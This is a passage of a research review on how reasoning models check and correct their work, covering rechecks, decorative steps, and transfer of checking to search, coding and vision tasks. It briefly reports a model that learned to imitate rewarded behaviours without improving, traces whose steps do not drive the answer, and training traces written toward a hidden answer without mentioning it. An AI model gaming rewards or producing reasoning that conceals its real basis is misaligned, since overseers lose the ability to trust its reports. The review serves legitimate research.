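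Stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues added a classifier that used only the question to predict whether the trace would contain a correction. When it predicted one, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of tokens.

### Why traces with more checks make better training data

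Training on the later text helps, which is surprising because that text corrects so little. Kang and colleagues took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of the training data, cutting every trace after its first candidate answer in the first version, after its second in the second, and so on. The model that had written each trace then added a final answer. Every version contained 28 million tokens, so the version with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions and the one with the longest covered only 3,405.

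The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on six candidate answers per trace raised average accuracy by 4.05 points over training on one, despite using fewer questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens after their first answer. With R1's traces, the difference was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers.

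Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text shows the model several ways to solve the same problem. If so, priming on traces full of checks may work partly because the checks are additional worked solutions. This would fit S²R, in which fine-tuning on checks mostly improved first attempts, and SkillFactory, whose traces often contain several correct attempts at one puzzle.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned to catch mistakes before giving a first answer. The method misses those early checks, so the first answers would seem better. The models used about as many tokens as before to reach their first answer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a short check needs few tokens.

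A second experiment varied the kind of check. For about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one trace with a correction and another that only confirmed a right answer. They mixed the two in five proportions, from no corrective traces to only corrective ones. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend. Models trained on more corrections did not become better at making them. After a wrong candidate answer, the next candidate was right 5.0–5.9% of the time for Llama and 3.6–4.6% for Qwen.

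Failed attempts in the examples mattered much more in Countdown, but they are also easier to recognise there. Kang and colleagues did not train their fine-tuned models further with RL, so their results explain only why the traces helped before RL. Accuracy before RL has often been a poor guide to accuracy after it.

In two publicly available models, RL improved first answers by 7.7 points (7 billion parameters) and 4.6 points (32 billion), while the contribution of the text after them grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already been trained on long reasoning traces. In S²R, by contrast, RL improved corrections more than first answers.

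### Self-correction and recovery from failures

Nyandwi and colleagues report more favourable results for self-correction. Their labels cover the whole trace, including revisions made before the first answer. Across 15 models and six benchmarks, three of which used images, self-correction appeared in 21–55% of traces from models trained to reason at length ("thinking models") and 3–15% of traces from the comparison models. Among text models, traces with self-correction were correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for traces without it, a Behavioural Lift of 12.4 points.

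When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the Lift was 27 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 8 points for the Instruct version. The Lift is plausibly larger within a question because this comparison removes the effect of difficulty. In a series of Qwen models that read images, however, the Lift shrank from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The largest thinking model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses.

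Nyandwi and colleagues also calculated how often a trace with at least one detected failure still ended in a right answer. On MATH-500, thinking models recovered in 40.8% of such traces and comparison models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, thinking models recovered in only 11.1% and comparison models in 24.5%, and the comparison models were also more accurate overall. Across the benchmarks, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher for traces that also contained self-correction.

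Not all of these recoveries are successful repairs. One of the seven failures on the researchers' list is a "lucky guess", a right answer reached through wrong reasoning, which counts as a recovery by definition. On MATH-500, 7.9% of the thinking models' traces and 3.6% of the comparison models' traces had this label. Together with the models' accuracy, these figures imply that lucky guesses, which involve no real repair, made up roughly 60% or more of the recoveries in both groups. If every wrong trace contains a detected failure, excluding lucky guesses lowers the recovery rate to about 21% for the thinking models and 7% for the comparison models, so the thinking models still do better.

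GPT-4o also had the correct answer when it labelled the traces. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows that a reference answer can strongly affect whether a judge reports errors. Seven language models looked for errors in 82 faulty traces that ended in wrong answers. When the researchers presented a trace's wrong answer as the certified answer, the judges reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference answer. When the researchers gave the judges a false reference for a sound trace, some judges began to report errors, and in 83% of these cases they placed the error in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

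This kind of bias could inflate the Lift of self-correction. When a model writes "wait, actually" and changes a value, a judge who knows that the trace ends correctly may label this as self-correction, but label the same words in a failed attempt as confusion. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove the problem, because the judge still knows which ones succeeded. Labels that require judging the quality of the reasoning, such as confidence calibration, are probably more vulnerable than self-correction. The bias could instead lower the Lift of recovery, since a judge who sees a right answer may overlook failures that the model recovered from.

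The labels are more informative about where self-correction comes from. Two versions of Olmo 3 share a base model and have gone through SFT but not the later training stages. The one fine-tuned on thinking traces corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, and the one fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions did so in 1.0%. However, the Lift of self-correction was no higher in the first (16.4 points) than in the second (20.6 points). SFT can evidently make self-correction much more common before RL without tying it more closely to right answers.

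### Interrupting checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' count leaves out checks made before the first answer, which could be the useful ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* includes those checks, and most of them are confirmatory too. Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of all steps in traces from four reasoning models. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and GPT-5 classified 85–95% of these rechecks as confirmatory.

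The researchers then interrupted the rechecks. Whenever a classifier detected the start of one, their program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. A second, selective version searched a store of 10,000 earlier rechecks for the 30 most similar to the current situation, and interrupted the model only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. The table gives the average changes over five mathematics benchmarks.

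| Model | Accuracy, all rechecks interrupted | Tokens | Accuracy, selective | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

These averages are not simple means of the five scores. Simple means give losses of 1.2 to 2.3 points when all rechecks are interrupted, and a gain of only 0.1 points for QwQ-32B when they are interrupted selectively. The paper's abstract claims a saving of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from interrupting every recheck on MATH-500. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

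The rechecks had some value, probably more than these losses suggest, because the models sometimes resumed a check after an interruption and the program ignored the next three steps each time to avoid a loop. The selective version reduced accuracy less, but it also interrupted fewer rechecks. The main experiments do not include a version that interrupts the same number at random, which would show whether using the store of past rechecks helps identify the useless ones.

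Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used a simpler signal, the probability of a reflection's first word. They found that the model was less certain about this word when the reflection only affirmed what came before than in other reflections, and could easily have continued with the solution instead. They therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability was below a chosen threshold.

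With the best threshold for each of five models, the method shortened responses by 8.4–18.7% and changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The researchers chose these thresholds using the same benchmarks they reported, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new problems. They also tried the method during RL that rewarded short correct answers. In one setting, adding the method made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses 16% shorter and its accuracy 0.9 points lower than with this RL alone.

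Corrections are rare, but some evidence suggests they matter on hard problems. When Liu and colleagues used their highest threshold, which blocked the most instances of "wait", accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all five models, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. On the easier MATH-500, the average loss was only 0.4 points. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, interrupting every recheck lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on the two AIME sets and 1.8 on MATH-500. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so the consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single difference. Blocking "wait" also removes some new ideas, not just checks.

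Another defence of confirmatory checks is that they help when the answer is uncertain. A model can't predict which check will find an error, and passing a check is also evidence that the answer is right. If passing triples the odds that an answer is right, as in the earlier example, a 50% chance becomes 75%, which is a better reason to stop. A 95% chance rises only to 98%.

None of these studies sorted the confirmations by how uncertain the answer was, so their results neither support nor refute this defence. However, the models did not seem to reserve their checks for uncertain answers. Six of the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied gave more candidate answers on the easier MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, every model had its highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500. Many of the confirmations were therefore of answers that were probably already correct.

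### Altering the text of a check

Interrupting a check shows whether the model needs it. Altering it shows whether the model uses what it says. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a trace, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

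$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) of a check is the average of two measurements: how much altering the check lowers the probability of the answer when the earlier steps are intact, and how much it does so when they are not. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11. The second measurement matters because a check that repeats a sound calculation may seem unnecessary when the earlier steps are intact, even if the model could have relied on the check alone.

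Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has very little effect on the answer. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less for this effect, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the earlier steps contained altered numbers, and the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct check.

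To test whether the model could have used such checks, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the model's activations while it processed a check it had ignored. At best, this led to the right answer in about 51% of the cases where the model had failed to follow its own correct check, so the information was available to the model in those cases.

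The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from traces, which largely preserved accuracy. When they fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened this way, its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% and its average response fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but these counts give 33%.)

A check with a low score may still be useful. Checks are most valuable when they fail and the model tries again. In this test, the model must answer immediately after the altered step, so it has no chance to detect a mismatch and go back. The model may also be right to discount a single correct check that contradicts all of the earlier steps.

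In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. At each step, they used the model's activations to estimate how likely it was to answer correctly, and picked out steps that hardly changed this estimate. Replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

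These steps include explanations and restatements as well as checks. Li and colleagues also selected them because the estimate barely moved, which partly guaranteed the result. A check that corrected a wrong answer would make the correct answer much more likely, so it would not be in this group. The experiment supports removing text that comes after the model has settled on the right answer, but provides little evidence about checks that could still change a wrong one. Inserting a mistake and letting the model continue is a better way to test those checks. In one such test, Qwen2.5-7B recovered more often after training on verdicts.

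## Transfer to other tasks and settings

When a model learns to check its work on one kind of problem, the habit of checking, the accuracy of its checks, and any gain in task accuracy may transfer separately to a new kind of problem. For example, the model may check every new answer but misjudge many of them, or it may answer the new questions more accurately for reasons that have little to do with checking.

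### SkillFactory outside Countdown

Sprague and colleagues primed and trained their SkillFactory models on three-number Countdown, then tested them on five other tasks. In the acronym task, the model picks words from a list so that their first letters spell an English word. In the letter puzzle, it makes a word of a given length from scrambled letters. The other tasks are multiplying two- to five-digit numbers, multiple-choice commonsense questions, and GSM8K. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

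| Task | Untrained | RL alone | SkillFactory, then RL | R1 traces, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 6.9% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 6.0% |
| Letter puzzle | 10.4% | 12.5% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| Multiplication | 29.8% | 24.4% | 35.0% | 37.1% |
| Commonsense questions | 55.7% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K | 59.2% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Average of these five | 32.4% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 38.8% |
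| Average with Countdown | 27.3% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 35.9% |

SkillFactory matches R1 distillation only when the average includes Countdown. On the five new tasks alone it is a point behind, though it did not need a stronger model. About four fifths of its lead over RL alone on these tasks comes from multiplication, in large part because RL alone made the model worse at it. RL alone lowered accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 36.1% to 14.5%, while the SkillFactory model reached 38.0%.

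The same thing happened on a larger scale with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across all versions of the new tasks, it averaged 54.8% before training, 32.9% after RL alone and 54.1% after SkillFactory and RL. RL alone cut its GSM8K score from 80.7% to 5.7%. SkillFactory kept the model from losing its general ability but did not raise its average, whereas priming on R1 traces raised it to 70.1%. Olmo 3 did improve, from an average of 47.5% before training to 67.4% after RL alone, 77.3% with SkillFactory and 80.0% with R1 traces.

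The critiques seem to matter for this protection. When Sprague and colleagues removed them from the small model's priming data, its accuracy on three-digit multiplication after RL was 14.0%, compared with 39.3% with the full data in the same set of tests. Models trained with RL alone tended to give very short or garbled answers on new tasks, so practice at writing critiques may have helped simply by keeping the model writing out its work, rather than by helping it catch its mistakes.

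### The habit transfers better than the verdicts

The small SkillFactory model went on checking outside Countdown. It gave about two answers per response on both the letter puzzle and three-digit multiplication, and wrote nearly as many explicit checks. The quality of its verdicts is harder to read from the F1 scores, because F1 depends on how many answers are right. The two scores together give a clearer figure. If F_r is the F1 for right answers, F_w the F1 for wrong ones, and both describe the same verdicts, the share of verdicts that were mistaken is

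$$E = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{F_r}{2(1-F_r)}+\dfrac{F_w}{2(1-F_w)}}$$

| Task | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Implied share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, three numbers | 0.96 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Countdown, four numbers | 0.65 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Letter puzzle, four letters | 0.34 | 0.82 | 72% |
| Multiplication, three digits | 0.35 | 0.81 | 71% |

On four-number Countdown, the verdicts were about as accurate as on the puzzles used in training. The F1 score for right answers still fell, because right answers were rarer and so each mistake lowered the score more. On the letter puzzle and multiplication, the verdicts themselves got worse.

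Sprague and colleagues take the scores above 0.8 as a sign that the model correctly rejects wrong answers. But a model that rejected every answer would score 0.81 if 68% of its answers were wrong. The low F1 for right answers means the model rejected many right answers, accepted many wrong ones, or both.

In multiplication, false rejections are a more likely problem than false acceptances. The obvious check is to multiply again, but a model that gets 38% of products right would confirm only about 38% of its correct answers. It would rarely accept a wrong answer, because two wrong products rarely agree. In the SkillFactory trace for 756 × 322, the check that gave 245,992 would have rejected even the correct product. The model later reached the correct product, 243,432, and accepted it, but the three numbers it added in that check sum to 244,188, and it wrote down the answer it was checking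 instead.

### Do easily checked tasks gain most?

Checking should help most on tasks like Countdown, where answers are easier to test than to find, because most of the answers the model accepts will be right. A product is no easier to check than to compute, and to check a commonsense answer the model has to rely on the same knowledge that produced it. The table shows how many points SkillFactory followed by RL gained over RL alone.

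| Task | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, four to six numbers | +9.3 | +11.3 | +14.2 |
| Acronyms | +3.4 | +13.2 | +8.7 |
| Letter puzzle | +0.3 | +5.7 | +32.3 |
| Multiplication | +10.6 | +24.0 | +1.5 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +81.6 | +10.0 |
| Commonsense questions | −1.8 | −3.7 | +1.5 |

Olmo 3 fits the prediction fairly well, with its largest gains on the letter puzzle and Countdown. The Qwen models don't fit it, since their largest gains are on multiplication and GSM8K, where RL alone had hurt performance most. The larger Qwen model also scored 3 points lower on acronyms and 8 points lower on the letter puzzle than its untrained version. As expected, both Qwen models gained least on commonsense questions, and Olmo 3 gained almost the least on them.

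A task can also be easy for a program to check but hard for a model. A program can check whether a string of letters is an English word by looking it up in a dictionary, but the small Qwen model was often unsure. The prediction is more plausible if "easy to check" means easy for the model, but these experiments didn't separately measure how easy checking was for the model.

### Broader training data and longer thinking

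Sprague and colleagues also tested SkillFactory on mathematics and science, using OpenThoughts questions and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After RL on 10,000 further questions, the model averaged 42.1% on four benchmarks when primed on 1,000 SkillFactory examples and 40.6% when primed on 10,000, compared with 38.0% for RL alone. Priming on QwQ traces beat RL alone only with 10,000 examples. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the model learns SkillFactory's format from few examples, but keeps learning new strategies and knowledge from additional traces by a stronger model.

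For questions that were too hard, the researchers produced some of these SkillFactory traces by putting the right answer in the prompt and telling the model to reason towards it without mentioning the hint. The model wrote its critiques without the hint. The test is also less demanding than going from Countdown to multiplication, because the training questions were of the same general kind as the benchmarks.

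Making a model think longer shows where its checks are useful. The small models trained on Countdown first wrote up to 4,096 tokens. The researchers then added a phrase or tag that started another attempt and let the model continue to 8,192 tokens. On Countdown, SkillFactory's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 22.8%, while RL alone gained only 1.2 points. SkillFactory lost 2.5 points on the letter puzzle, which would be expected if a model that judges its answers poorly sometimes replaces a right one. On multiplication, it gained 1.3 points, compared with 6.9 for RL alone. Across all six tasks, RL alone gained more from the extra thinking (2.1 points) than SkillFactory did (1.0). Part of the benefit came from breaking the models out of loops.

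### Checking against sources in web search

Jin and colleagues, whose web-search agents check by consulting other sources instead of rereading their own work, chose the behaviours to teach by comparing successes with failures. They took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B did not, and had Gemini models explain the differences and merge them into four behaviours:

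- Information verification: confirming a result across sources and citing evidence.
- Authority evaluation: noticing conflicts between sources and preferring the more reliable one.
- Adaptive search: changing the query in light of earlier results.
- Error recovery: recognising a mistake and correcting course.

The priming data came from sampling ten Gemini traces per question and keeping those in which a language model found all four behaviours. About half of the kept traces ended in a right answer. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three web benchmarks.

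| Priming traces | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random selection | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Right answers only | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 11.8 | 22.3 |

The set with all four behaviours performed worst of the three kinds of priming before RL and best after it. Its lead over RL alone was smaller on seven question-answering benchmarks that require combining several facts, where the score was 65.5 with priming and 61.7 without. Priming also helped Llama-3.2-3B, whose score rose from 14.5 to 19.9 on the web benchmarks and from 66.4 to 70.9 on the question-answering benchmarks.

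Verification probably explains little of the difference between the three sets. It already appeared in 72% of the randomly selected web traces and 86% of those with correct answers, whereas error recovery appeared in only 36% and 28%. The selected traces were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 4.6 in the random set. Selection mostly added error recovery, attention to authority and persistence.

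RL alone did not teach Qwen these behaviours. The share of its traces with verification fell from 28.3% to 25.2%, and the share with error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2%. Jin and colleagues then added 0.1 to the reward for each behaviour a trace contained. Verification rose to 67.3% and error recovery to 86.5%, but the model performed worse than with RL alone. They conclude that it had learned to imitate the behaviours for the reward.

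Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, reported a similar result for agents that work through a computer's command line. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, verifying the result before declaring a task finished was one of the two behaviours that best predicted success. Rewarding verification made the model verify more often but did not improve its scores, while penalising repeated commands did improve them.

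Habits learned in some domains carried over to others in that study. After RL on debugging and system administration alone, the model solved 49.2% of held-out tasks from eight domains, compared with 32.3% before RL and 53.9% after RL on all eight. On data tasks, which it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. Six behaviours the researchers tracked also shifted in the untrained domains. This is good evidence that RL changes general working habits, but those habits go well beyond checking.

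### Coding agents

An agent that repairs software can check its work by running the code instead of relying on its own opinion, though these checks depend on the tests it writes. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, studied a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. When the untrained model reviewed its repair up to three times, 78–85% of the reviews changed no code. It solved 36.8% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 37.8% it solved in a run with a single attempt.

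The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,061 repair examples and applied RL. The reward depended on whether the repair was correct and whether the model's test caught faulty versions of it. The first-attempt results on 270 problems kept out of training were as follows.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 31.9% | 35.9% |
| With SFT | 35.2% | 43.0% |

RL added 4.0 points to the original model's score and 7.8 to the fine-tuned model's. This is the clearest sign in a model of this size that earlier training can increase the gain from RL. However, better self-verification may not explain the larger gain. The fine-tuning examples also taught the model to look for faults in more places and vary its repairs, and SFT did little to improve its judgments of whether a repair was correct, which Mohsin and colleagues measured on a fixed set of right and wrong repairs.

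| Stage | e− | e+ | (1 − e−)/e+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| After SFT | 0.28 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| RL on correct repairs only | 0.26 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| RL on repairs and tests | 0.20 | 0.13 | 6.3 |

Most of the improvement in verdicts came from rewarding good tests during RL. Giving the untrained model's repairs to the trained verifier raised the success rate from 31.9% to 36.5%, so the better verdicts were useful even without better repairs.

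Gains in problem solving and verification both transferred in part. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, the model solved 20.2% with SFT and RL and 15.5% with RL alone, but the precision of its acceptances was almost the same (24.7% and 24.5%). On SWE-PolyBench, SFT improved both solve rate and precision. On DeepSWE, the model solved no problems at any stage, although its verdicts improved. The verifier rejected 91% of faulty versions made by methods used in its training, but only 74% of wrong repairs from unrelated models.

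### Models that read images

Rereading a written answer can't reveal what a model overlooked in a picture, so several methods make the model look at the picture again. *Think, Look, and Revise (2026)* trained a 3-billion-parameter model to call visual tools and correct itself. With SFT and RL, the model scored 83.8 on CVBench, a test of visual perception, compared with 75.3 with RL alone and 77.9 with SFT alone. On CountBench, a counting test, it scored only 2.9 points higher with both than with RL alone. The SFT stage also taught the format for calling the tools, which the model trained with RL alone had to discover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning to check.

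*Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SFT without RL. When the model flags part of its answer as doubtful, a second model marks the relevant region of the image, and the first model answers again. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.7 on MM-Vet, a general test, compared with 56.6 before training and 61.0 after SFT on the same data formatted as plain questions and answers.

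The model took a second look at 19.8% of the questions. This corrected a wrong answer in 69.0% of these cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.5%, which is far better than most results for revising text. But if the second look raised the overall score by about 13 points, as these rates imply, the first answers must have scored only about 54, below the untrained model. (Both figures are approximate because MM-Vet gives partial credit.) The training included the wrong first answers as text to imitate, so the model may have learned to make some of the mistakes that it then corrected. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning (2026)* avoids part of this problem by leaving the first answer out of the loss in examples that contain corrections.

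### Evidence from larger models

There is less controlled evidence for larger models. Yao and colleagues tested their overall method on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they tested the reward for verification only at 8 billion. The 27-billion-parameter run also had no priming stage. The coding experiment at 30 billion compared RL with and without SFT, but the SFT data mixed checking with other skills. *ASTRO* compared priming with and without search at 70 billion, but its traces combined checking with backtracking.

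DeepSeekMath-V2, a much larger model, received the most direct training in self-verification. Shao and colleagues, who developed it, conclude that language models can learn to evaluate their own complex reasoning. They also report a gold-medal score at the 2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. But they did not compare the model with a version that lacked the verifier training. None of these four studies separates the effect of early practice at self-verification from the effects of the rest of a large model's training.
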